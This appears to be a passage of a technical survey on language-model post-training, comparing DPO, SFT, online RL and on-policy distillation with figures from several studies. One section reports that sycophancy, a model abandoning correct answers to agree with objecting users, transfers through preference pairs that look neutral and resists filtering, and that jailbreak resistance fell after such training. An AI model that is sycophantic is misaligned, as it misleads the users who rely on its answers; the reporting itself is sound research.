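Two language models from one family probably share many mistakes, which would help. But they may also share mistakes with the student, and the proof that most teacher pairs work assumes they don't. The theorem also uses a simpler loss than DPO, with no reference model to limit how much the student changes.

### The same argument for language models

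Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, describe what DPO learns when one model, C, writes every chosen answer and another, R, writes every rejected one. The reward that best explains the labels is then $\log\big(p_C(y \mid x)/p_R(y \mid x)\big)$. Putting this reward into the closed form for preference training gives

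$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The student keeps its own distribution but raises the probability of any answer that C writes more often than R does. The example below uses invented numbers for the three earlier answers and $\beta = 1$.

| | Quality | Rejected model | Chosen model | Student before | Student after |
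|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 5% | 10% | 20% | 26.6% |
| B | 0.7 | 25% | 40% | 60% | 63.9% |
| C | 0.2 | 70% | 50% | 20% | 9.5% |
| Average quality | | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Perfect imitation of the chosen model would lower the student's average from 0.66 to 0.48, while preference training raises it to 0.73. At $\beta = 0.1$ the optimum would be 0.93. Weak pairs can therefore raise the student above the average quality of its training answers, but not above A, because the student is still limited to answers it can write itself.

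The formula has no term for quality, so the student should pick up every difference between the two models, wanted or not. Blank and colleagues tested this with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. They measured how often a model answered a factual question correctly and then switched to a wrong answer after the user objected. Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose preference data include many pairs that contrast two models' answers, did so 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

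Most of the increase came from pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model is 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, and training on them with the labels reversed gave 0.6%. Across 15 students trained on pairs from different models, the log-ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half the increase that DPO did.

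The pairs contain almost nothing that looks like sycophancy, so a developer who reads them would probably not notice the problem. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and the chosen answers agree with the user's stance slightly less often than the rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible, out of about 260,000, didn't lower the rate of sycophancy.

The pattern is similar for safety. Qwen2.5 3B is worse than Qwen2.5 1.5B at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), scoring 57.6 to the smaller model's 71.1. Tülu's score fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after it was trained to prefer the 3B model's answers to the 1.5B model's. It also fell with the original Tülu 3 pairs, to 79.1, so Geng and colleagues think the shared prompts caused part of the drop and the difference between the two Qwen models caused the rest.

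### Reasoning, and labels that are wrong

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on mathematical reasoning with Nemotron-8B as the student. In one dataset, the chosen answers came from a 7-billion-parameter model, s1-7B, and the rejected ones from its 3-billion-parameter relative, and none were checked. In the other, the chosen answers were DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions and the rejected ones were its incorrect solutions. DPO gave similar gains with both datasets. SFT on the chosen answers improved the student when they came from DeepSeek-R1 but made it worse when they came from s1-7B.

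They also varied whether the final answers in each pair were correct, using a single model's solutions to the same 3,500 problems. Before training, the student averaged about 71.1% on mathematics. Training it to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones gave the best result, 73.0%, but even training it to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones gave a small gain. The worst of the four combinations, in which both solutions were incorrect, reached 71.9%.

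Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, not in the final answer. This is possible, but when the preferred solution is wrong and the rejected one is right, the preferred one should on average have worse reasoning too. Some of the gain may therefore come from DPO training on solutions like these, whatever the labels. Training with random labels would help test this. In Geng's experiments, by contrast, reversing the labels made the student worse.

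In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a stronger student, Qwen3-8B, on pairs only from models that scored below it. The best single source of pairs raised the student's average on four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks by 4.7 points. Training a separate set of added weights on each of three sources and merging them raised it by 6.8 points. Training on all the pairs together did worse than using the best source alone, so the differences between weak models don't simply add up.

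When the student had to search for information in a strict format, DPO reduced the share of correctly formatted answers from 97% to 83%. Sun and colleagues switched to ORPO, whose SFT component brought the share back to 97%. SFT on the chosen answers alone made the student worse.

### How Olmo 3 used the method

The developers of Olmo 3 used the recipe for a full set of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. For the version that reasons at length, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports these averages over ten benchmarks for a development version of the 7B model.

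| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected answers | 35.1 |
| Student after SFT | 70.3 |
| Further SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

The chosen model was 13 points stronger than the student, and the student stayed far below it, so this experiment does not test whether a student can exceed its data. It does show that pairs can help where imitation fails, because further SFT on the same answers lowered the score on every benchmark.

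The harm from SFT is surprising, since Geng and colleagues found that SFT helps when the teacher is stronger than the student. The Olmo developers suggest that Qwen3 32B's answers were weaker than the roughly 2.3 million examples the student had already learned from, many of which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. If they are right, the student's earlier training data matter more than its current score for predicting whether more imitation will help. A mismatch between the teacher's and student's reasoning styles, as in the previous section, could also contribute.

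DPO raised the average score mainly through gains in mathematics, coding and logic puzzles, while instruction following on IFEval fell from 79.7 to 75.2. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the final 7B model also solved more problems after DPO when it had up to 32 attempts at each, so DPO did more than make it more consistent on problems it could already solve.

For the version that answers without long reasoning, the developers first tried to improve an older set of preference data with newer models and a better judge, GPT-4.1. The new pairs did not help and even did some harm, probably because nearly all the models were now good, so the chosen and rejected answers were too alike. The pairs from the 72B and 32B Qwen models failed in a similar way. The developers then included answers from weaker models in every set and used the worst answer as the rejected one. These pairs clearly worked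 better than the older data, and combining them with the pairs based on model size worked better than using either alone.

Performance peaked at different amounts of preference data for different tasks and then declined, so the developers tuned the size of the dataset. The logistic-regression example and the bold headers both suggest why stopping early matters, since the pairs indicate which way to change the student but not how far. Larger models also write longer answers, which taught students to be wordy, so for chat the developers kept only pairs in which the two answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

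### When the student finds the chosen answers unlikely

The students in these experiments had all been fine-tuned before, so they could probably have written something like the chosen answers themselves. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) tested five base models, which were less able to do this. They trained the models using solutions saved from a teacher's own reinforcement learning, along with a record of which were correct. One teacher was Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on about 12,000 problems from MATH. The table gives the students' accuracy on MATH-500.

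| Student | Before | SFT on correct solutions | DPO on correct over incorrect | Short SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.7% | 72.2% | 76.2% | 75.5% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 55.1% | 54.6% | 58.8% | 59.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.3% | 46.3% | 52.2% | 54.6% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 37.9% | 47.5% | 42.8% | 51.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.8% | 18.6% | 7.2% | 17.1% |

The SFT and DPO columns use randomly chosen saved solutions. For each problem, the last column uses the solutions most likely under the teacher.

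DPO beat SFT for three students but did clearly worse for the other two, Gemma-2-2B and LFM2.5-1.2B. Tiwari and colleagues had expected DPO to fail for students that assign a low probability to the chosen solutions, and Gemma-2-2B assigned the lowest. With solutions from a second teacher, LFM2.5-1.2B also assigned a low probability to the chosen solutions and again did worse with DPO than with SFT. Low ability alone doesn't explain the pattern, because LFM2.5-1.2B started ahead of Qwen2.5-1.5B but gained much less from DPO.

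The weight $\sigma(-\beta\,\Delta s)$ in the DPO gradient, where $\Delta s$ is the gap between the two log-ratios, may explain this. It starts at 0.5 however unlikely the answers are. When both are far from anything the student would write, early updates can change their log-probabilities greatly. If $\Delta s$ reaches 40 with $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to 0.018 and the pair has almost no further effect. The student then distinguishes between the two answers but is still very unlikely to write the correct one.

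A short round of SFT before DPO largely fixed this problem, which is much like the cold-start problem. The SFT used 519 solutions to problems that the teacher always solved, while DPO used 10,378 pairs. With the selected pairs, Gemma reached 4.3% after DPO alone and 17.1% when SFT came first. For the three students that already did well with DPO, adding SFT changed the result by at most three points.

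But Gemma's 17.1% is slightly below the 18.6% it reached with SFT on random correct solutions, so training on the pairs did no better than imitation. Each result comes from a single training run, and five students are too few to separate the effect of unlikely answers from other differences between model families. A more direct test would train one student on two sets of pairs with the same quality delta, one in a style to which the student assigns high probability and the other in a style to which it assigns low probability.

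## Why online reinforcement learning can beat likelihood training on the same preferences

If a student would rarely generate the answers in its preference pairs, one remedy is to train it on answers that it does generate. Online methods fit a reward model to the existing pairs, have the student generate new answers, and train it on the reward model's scores. This usually works better than running DPO on the pairs directly, and Swamy and colleagues set out to explain why. The result is puzzling because only the reward model scores the new answers, and all its information about people's preferences comes from the same pairs.

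The *data processing inequality* makes the puzzle precise. Let $Q$ stand for people's true preferences, $\mathcal{D}_p$ for the pairs, and $S$ for anything computed from the pairs, with or without random numbers. Then

$$I(Q; S) \le I(Q; \mathcal{D}_p),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A reward model is one possible $S$, and a set of new answers with the reward model's scores is another. Neither can contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs did.

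### When both routes lead to the same student

SFT and DPO are both maximum likelihood training, which looks for the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The data are answers for SFT and the critic's choices for DPO. Swamy and colleagues prove that online training produces the same student as direct likelihood training on the pairs, under two main assumptions. Both methods must optimize exactly, and reward models and students must be equally expressive, so that every reward function $r(x,y)$ a reward model can represent equals $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ for some student.

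The simplest version leaves out the reference model and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy. Direct training finds the student $\hat\pi$ whose log-probabilities best explain the critic's choices. Fitting a reward model minimizes the same loss over the same set of functions, so it finds $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$. The reinforcement learning step then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat r(x,y)] + H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \hat\pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = -\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi),$$

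which is highest when $\pi = \hat\pi$. The detour through a reward model leads back to where direct training had already arrived. A second version restores the reference model and shows that RLHF and DPO agree, provided that the student can represent the best solution.

The proof holds for any number of pairs, whatever they cover, so the two methods should tie. If one consistently wins, an assumption of the proof has failed. The theorem only compares methods trained on the same pairs, so it doesn't predict a tie between imitating GPT-4's answers and learning from its judgements, which are different data.

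A related result concerns SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which treats each training answer as better than one the student has just written, much as DITTO does. Swamy and colleagues analyse a version with a linear loss instead of DPO's curved one. Its expected gradient is the SFT gradient plus the term

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

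On average, the student's own samples contribute nothing, so linear SPIN is a noisier form of SFT. This is consistent with DITTO's lead over SFT, because DITTO uses the DPO loss, which weights pairs differently once the student has moved away from the reference model, and the weighted terms no longer cancel.

### Testing the explanations on summaries

The experiments used open Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each student trained first on about 117,000 Reddit summaries and then on about 93,000 preference pairs. To keep the comparison fair, Swamy and colleagues used DPO with the same settings for both methods. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the student, with one added layer to output a score, and was trained on the same pairs.

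For online DPO, the student wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new preference pair. The student did this once for all posts, so the method was less online than PPO, which samples continually. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, and the lead stayed roughly constant as the number of preference pairs grew. An online round also improved students that had already been trained with offline DPO.

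Several explanations failed at least one test.

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online students train for longer | Give offline DPO a second pass | Online DPO still led |
| Online students exploit GPT-4o's tastes | Measure the training objective instead | An online round still helped |
| Extra samples make optimization easier | Nearly triple the data for online DPO | Almost no change |
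| Reward models make better use of varied data | Use only pairs written by the SFT student | An online round still improved the offline DPO student |

However, when the original pairs in the last test came from the SFT student, online DPO starting from that student lost its usual lead and only matched offline DPO. One would expect this if training on the student's own answers is valuable in itself, because the offline data were then on-policy too. Swamy and colleagues doubt that explanation mainly because such answers add no information. But the data processing inequality only limits what an ideal learner could extract from the pairs, and doesn't guarantee that one pass of DPO, about 730 updates here, extracts all of it.

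### Checking a seating plan and making one

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that judging an answer is simpler than producing one. Suppose some guests at a wedding can't stand each other. Anyone with a list of the feuds can check a seating plan in a minute, but finding a plan that works may take all evening. Someone who saw only pairs of plans, with the better one marked, might soon work out who mustn't sit together. They could then try plans until one passed. Learning to write good plans directly, without working out the feuds, would take many more examples.

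Similarly, a reward model may need relatively few pairs to learn a simple rule for good summaries. Reinforcement learning then looks for a student that does well by that rule, so the procedure considers only students that are optimal for some simple rule, whereas offline DPO searches among all possible students. Swamy and colleagues therefore conclude, in the abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026, that online training needs less data.

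This is compatible with the theorem, even though equal expressive power means there are as many possible reward models as students. The explanation assumes that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they could represent complicated ones. A student is the more complicated function because its choice of first token has to account for every way the answer could continue, whereas a reward model only has to score the finished answer.

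*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can learn more accurately than DPO from the same preference pairs in a task with two-token answers. The reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ pairs, a reward model can exploit this and reach an error of order $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, because the student's first-token probabilities combine the reward with the reference model's behavior. If $d$ is 4,096 and 5% of the features matter, DPO's bound is about 2.4 times as large, ignoring constants. The proof needs an estimator that is hard to compute, and the bound for a more practical one is too weak to establish an advantage. In a small experiment with GPT-2 Large and 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, ordinary reward models predicted preferences better than DPO when data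 were scarce.

Swamy and colleagues found a similar pattern in summarization. Reward models with a separate scoring layer were better at predicting held-out preferences and at picking the best of many summaries than models that used the student's token probabilities as the score. A reward model much smaller than the student picked about as well as one the same size, and a much larger one was no better, which suggests that judging these summaries is fairly simple.

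### Removing the gap

If the gap causes the advantage, removing it should remove the advantage. Swamy and colleagues tried this in two ways.

They first made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries. GPT-4o supplied and judged the training pairs. An online round after offline DPO now improved the win rate by only about 1 point. In the second test, they made judging harder by scoring full-length summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. Anyone who knows the reference can both score a summary and write a perfect one, so judging is no easier than writing. The online round brought no improvement. A second pass of offline DPO helped slightly, so the students hadn't reached their limit.

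Both results fit the hypothesis, but neither isolates the effect of the gap. The student wrote its 25 candidates at a temperature of 0.1, which makes short answers very repetitive. If it had two options at every step, with probabilities in the ratio 5 to 3, it would pick the second only 0.6% of the time at this temperature. All 25 candidates would then be identical for about 47% of posts if summaries were five tokens long, the limit in this test, but for only 0.03% at the usual limit of 53 tokens. A pair of identical summaries gives DPO no training signal, so online training may have failed because it had few useful pairs. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model was trained on ranked pairs of summaries, not on the references themselves, so its scores may have been unreliable. Most explanations of online training would predict no benefit from an unreliable reward model.

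The hypothesis also implies that offline training should catch up with enough data, but online training's lead didn't shrink over the amounts of data that Swamy and colleagues tested. They suggest that learning to write good summaries directly takes far more preference pairs than they had. That is possible, but the prediction remains unconfirmed.

### Judging without being able to write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, agree that a DPO student's implicit reward often ranks answers worse than a separate reward model does, but they dispute the argument that this happens because the student must also learn to write answers. They prove that the implicit reward can put every right answer ahead of every wrong one by a margin $\delta$ even if the total probability of right answers grows by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With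 $\delta/\beta = 5$, that probability might rise from one in a billion to only about one in seven million.

The test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. A Pythia model with one billion parameters never wrote a correct route, although it learned to tell correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy using its implicit reward. A separate reward model reached 98.0%.

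Razin and colleagues instead blame the implicit reward's dependence on particular words. In one test, models learned to prefer four statements of agreement to four of disagreement. On paraphrases of the same statements, separate reward models were still right every time, while implicit rewards were right about 2% of the time. In more realistic tests, implicit rewards did worse than separate reward models on paraphrases and translations, but about as well or better on new subjects.

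This offers another reason why Swamy's separate reward models predicted preferences better. It also fits the ROUGE-L result, since relying on exact words doesn't hurt a model when exact words determine the score. But the route experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from the generation-verification gap. It shows that DPO can teach a student to judge routes without teaching it to write correct ones, and online training is meant to use that judgement to improve what the student writes. Online training would still fail here unless the student sometimes wrote a correct route for the reward model to identify.

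### What the pairs have to cover

Song and colleagues explain the online advantage by what the pairs cover. Their guarantee for DPO requires *global coverage*. For some constant $C$, every possible student $\pi$ must satisfy

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and answer } y,$$

where the reference model also writes the answers in the pairs. Since some student could give any answer with certainty, the reference must give every answer a probability of at least $1/C$. For RLHF, the inequality only has to hold for students within a certain KL divergence of the reference. The pairs then need to cover the answers that students near the starting model would give, but not every conceivable one.

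A small example shows why DPO needs more. Suppose the reference model writes answers A and B but never C, and $\beta = 0.1$. A DPO student's implicit reward is only 0.01 lower than the ideal student's for both A and B. The difference between the two rewards is still correct, so the DPO loss is the same as for the ideal student. But the probabilities of A and B have both fallen by a factor of $e^{-0.1}$, and the missing 9.5% goes to C, which appears in no preference pair. RLHF's KL penalty would prevent this.

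Global coverage is unrealistic for language models. With about 50,000 possible tokens and 53-token summaries, $C$ would have to exceed $10^{249}$. DPO often works anyway, partly because a model doesn't learn about each answer separately. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three answers described by the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), which start out equally likely. If the pairs prefer the second answer to the third, training raises the weight on the first feature and lowers the weight on the second. At one point in training, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The first answer has become more likely without appearing in any pair, while the preferred answer has become less likely. This is another way for a student to exceed its data, though it does harm if the first answer is bad.

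Song and colleagues proposed HyPO to fix the weakness of DPO by adding a KL penalty computed on the student's own unlabelled answers. On Reddit summaries, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. It also kept both students closer to the reference model, though PPO still did better. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) reports a similar difference between online reinforcement learning and SFT. When the two methods performed similarly on a new task, reinforcement learning tended to stay closer to the starting model and preserved more of its earlier abilities.

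The coverage and generation-verification accounts can both be true. Coverage explains why an offline student may drift towards answers that nobody judged, while the generation-verification gap explains why a reward model may learn more from the same pairs. HyPO's gains of 4 to 6 points suggest coverage matters, and Swamy and colleagues accept it as a contributing factor. They doubt it is the whole explanation, because the KL penalty didn't close the gap with online methods and their own online and offline runs used the same regularizer.

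The two theories are also mathematically compatible. Song and colleagues assume that a reward model's scores are bounded, whereas the implicit reward of a DPO student has no natural limit. The equivalence theorem requires the two kinds of reward function to be equally expressive, and under this assumption they are not. The theories do differ when preference pairs cover every plausible answer but are few in number. Coverage alone would predict a tie, while the generation-verification gap would still favour online training.

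### When DPO and RLHF are equivalent

Shi and colleagues work out what happens with unlimited data when the models can't represent the right solution.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Student can represent the best policy** | Tie | DPO does at least as well |
| **Student can't** | RLHF does at least as well | Either can win |

In the last case, RLHF and DPO still perform equally well if the reward model and student have equal expressive power, and online DPO can beat both. But online DPO gains information in this analysis, because it receives new judgements from the true critic rather than from a reward model trained on old ones.

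In May 2026, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, proposed a further condition. Write $\delta_\pi$ for the log-probability that a model gives the chosen answer minus the one it gives the rejected answer, and $\Delta r$ for the difference in their true rewards. The best RLHF student satisfies

$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

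If the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer, $\delta_{\pi^*}$ can be negative. Suppose the reference gives the chosen answer 1% of the time and the rejected one 50%, with $\Delta r = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. The best RLHF student is still nearly seven times as likely to give the rejected answer as the chosen one. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is positive for every pair. Otherwise, they say, DPO keeps pushing the student towards the chosen answer, while RLHF leaves it favouring the rejected one.

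The condition is useful for checking whether the solution that the two methods share prefers the answer people chose, but it isn't really a condition for equivalence. DPO pushes $\delta_\pi$ upwards without limit whenever a pair has a single fixed label, even if $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is positive. If many judgements of the same pair split as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the DPO loss is lowest exactly at $\delta_{\pi^*}$, whatever its sign. The algebra behind DPO holds either way, a point also acknowledged in an appendix to the paper.

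Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated the condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct with $\beta = 0.1$. But the average $\Delta r/\beta$ was only 0.20, which implies a reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would then pick the chosen answer about 50.5% of the time. Real preferences are surely clearer than that, so the rewards were probably on the wrong scale. The 45.5% is therefore close to the share of pairs in which the model gave the rejected answer a higher probability, which can happen just because the chosen answer is longer.

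The experiments show that DPO performs worse from a bad starting point. Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the rejected answers from 20% to 40% of the data, then applied DPO to the remaining pairs. DPO scored 15% to 17% on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, while CPO, their variant that requires a larger margin in favour of the chosen answer, scored 24% to 28%. Without the initial training on rejected answers, CPO's lead was only 1.5 points. They didn't train an RLHF student, so the results don't show whether RLHF would have done better.

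### What this means for synthetic data

Swamy and colleagues compared two ways of using the same preferences, but didn't train a student to imitate a stronger model's summaries. Their explanation still suggests that a developer should pay for a strong model's judgements as well as its answers when judging answers well is much easier to learn than writing them well. In that case, a reward model trained on the strong model's choices can guide the student towards answers that it couldn't easily have learned to write by imitation.

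The main comparison in the chat experiments with GPT-4 used offline DPO, which can't take full advantage of judgements that are easy to learn. DPO's tie with SFT therefore doesn't show that judging chat answers is as hard as writing them, and the summarization results suggest that judging may be easier.

Before choosing a method, a developer could test how simple judging is by training reward models of several sizes on the same judgements. If a small one ranks new answers as well as a large one, judging is probably simple, and online training is worth the extra compute. If judging is no easier than writing, as with two-word summaries, a reward model adds little to what a good teacher's answers already contain. The developer then needs only a good teacher, prompts that cover the task, and a student able to imitate the answers.

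## Reasoning models: teacher traces, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation

A program can check the final answer to many problems in mathematics and programming, so a developer can train a model on them by reinforcement learning without preference pairs, a reward model or a teacher. In the best-known comparison, reinforcement learning did clearly worse than imitation on such problems, even though their generation-verification gap is usually wide, which might be expected to favor reinforcement learning.

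### One base model trained two ways

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of reasoning (a *trace*) before it answers. DeepSeek first trained a very large base model by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding only correct final answers and the right format. This raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. For R1 itself, DeepSeek combined rounds of SFT with reinforcement learning, and the model scored 79.8%.

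DeepSeek then used R1 as a teacher for several smaller open models. It trained them with SFT on about 800,000 examples for two or three passes, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), an intermediate version of R1 wrote candidate solutions for this training set, and DeepSeek kept the best and added examples of other kinds of task.

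To test whether a smaller model could do without the teacher, DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B, one of the same base models, by reinforcement learning. Training ran for more than 10,000 steps. At each step, the student generated 16 solutions to each of 32 problems, for a total of over five million.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
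| Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B after SFT on R1's traces | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The distilled student outperformed the student trained with reinforcement learning on every benchmark. On AIME, a single answer from the distilled student was correct more often than a majority vote over 64 answers from the other student, which scored 60%.

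This doesn't mean SFT is a better algorithm than reinforcement learning, because R1's traces already contain the results of reinforcement learning on a model about twenty times the student's size. That training took roughly 147,000 GPU hours in total. The experiment compares copying those results with trying to rediscover them on a smaller model, and copying is the better choice when someone else has already trained the teacher.

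Response coverage probably explains much of the difference, because a trace can contain steps that the student would rarely try on its own. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this by comparing a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained by reinforcement learning and a version distilled from R1. It measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's for every k, whereas the version trained by reinforcement learning seemed limited to what the base model could already do.

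DeepSeek concludes that distillation works very well and takes little computing power, while a small model that relies on reinforcement learning needs enormous computing power and may still do worse. It also concludes that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. The table is consistent with the second conclusion, since the distilled student scores below R1 on every benchmark in it. But the table doesn't show how far either method could go, because DeepSeek didn't apply reinforcement learning after distillation, which it expected to help substantially.

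### On-policy distillation, step by step

SFT on traces gives the student detailed guidance, but only on the teacher's solutions. Reinforcement learning works on the student's own solutions, but only says whether the final answer was right. *On-policy distillation* combines the two useful halves:

1. The student writes an answer to a training prompt.
2. The teacher reads that answer and computes, for each token, the probability it would have given to that token after the same preceding text.
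3. Each token gets a score, the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with a positive score more likely and tokens with a negative score less likely.
5. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

If the student gave a token a probability of 40% and the teacher would have given it 10%, the score is $\log(0.1/0.4) \approx -1.39$. This scoring doesn't require the teacher to generate any text or anyone to know the correct answer.

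The scores come from the reverse KL divergence, which on-policy distillation usually minimizes:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, p_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log p_T(y \mid x)\big] - H(\pi_\theta).$$

The right-hand side is a reinforcement learning objective. The reward is the log-probability the teacher gives to the student's answer, plus a bonus for entropy, so the teacher acts as a critic that scores every token. An exact treatment would also credit each token with its effect on the scores of later tokens, but common implementations use only the token's own score.

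The on-policy distillation loss is minimized at $\pi_\theta = p_T$, as is the SFT loss. With perfect training, both methods would copy the teacher exactly, so on-policy distillation doesn't raise the data ceiling in theory. Any advantage must come from imperfect training or from students that can't match the teacher exactly.

### Qwen3: a tenth of the computing time

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter student. Both runs started from the same checkpoint, already fine-tuned on teachers' answers, and used only mathematics and programming problems. Numbers in brackets are pass@64.

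| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teachers' answers | 55.0% (90.0%) | 42.8% (83.3%) | 92.4% | 42.0% | – |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% (90.0%) | 55.5% (83.3%) | 94.8% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% (93.3%) | 65.5% (86.7%) | 97.0% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better on all of these benchmarks with a tenth of the GPU hours. The usual explanation, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer, however long the answer is, while a teacher's scores carry information about every token. This is a fair explanation of the speed, but it overstates the difference in information, because the teacher and student score most tokens similarly and many of their differences are about wording.

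As in the R1 comparison, the 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher. The student also scored below its teacher. The teachers for Qwen3's smaller models were Qwen3-32B and the larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, and even the 32B model scores 81.4% on AIME 2024 and 72.9% on AIME 2025.

The pass@64 figures are weak evidence for the report's further conclusion that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve, while reinforcement learning didn't. Each AIME has 30 problems, so the rises from 90.0% to 93.3% and from 83.3% to 86.7% each represent one more problem solved.

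The recipe of SFT on teachers' answers followed by on-policy distillation has remained in use. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for Alibaba's small vision-language models.

### Errors that compound

The classical argument for training on the student's own answers comes from robotics and dates from 2010. SFT trains the student only to continue the teacher's text, but when the student answers by itself, it has to continue its own. One mistake can put it in a situation absent from its training, where it is more likely to make another.

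Suppose the student departs from the teacher's path with probability $\varepsilon$ at each token, and that every token after the first departure is wrong. An answer of $H$ tokens then contains about $\varepsilon H^2/2$ wrong tokens on average, as long as departures are rare. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $H = 1{,}000$, the average is nearly 50. It would be only 0.1 if the student recovered immediately after each departure. Reasoning traces often run to many thousands of tokens, so this quadratic growth looks like a serious problem.

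DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, fixes this by letting the student act, then training it on what the teacher would have done in the situations the student reached. The error then grows in proportion to $H$, if the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to text.

The quadratic figure is a worst case, though. Foster, Block and Misra proved in 2024 that imitation with the ordinary SFT loss can match DAgger's guarantees if the student can represent the teacher. A language model can also correct earlier errors in its own reasoning. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether compounding errors matter in practice.

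### Whose samples, and which objective

If compounding errors were the main problem with SFT, a student should do better when trained on its own answers than on the teacher's, with everything else held fixed. Most comparisons change several things at once, but Piskorz and colleagues separated them in September 2026. They distilled Llama 3.1 8B into Llama 3.2 1B on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, and tested each combination of answer source and KL direction at two learning rates, with three runs of each.

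The best average accuracy was 72% when training on the student's own answers and 73% when training on the teacher's. With forward KL, every combination of answer source and learning rate scored between 71% and 73%, while with reverse KL the scores ranged from 35% to 72%. The source of the answers therefore made almost no difference at the best settings, but a poor choice of objective and learning rate could lower accuracy by more than 30 points.

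The gradients explain why the two objectives behave so differently. For a token $v$, the gradients with respect to the student's raw score for $v$ are

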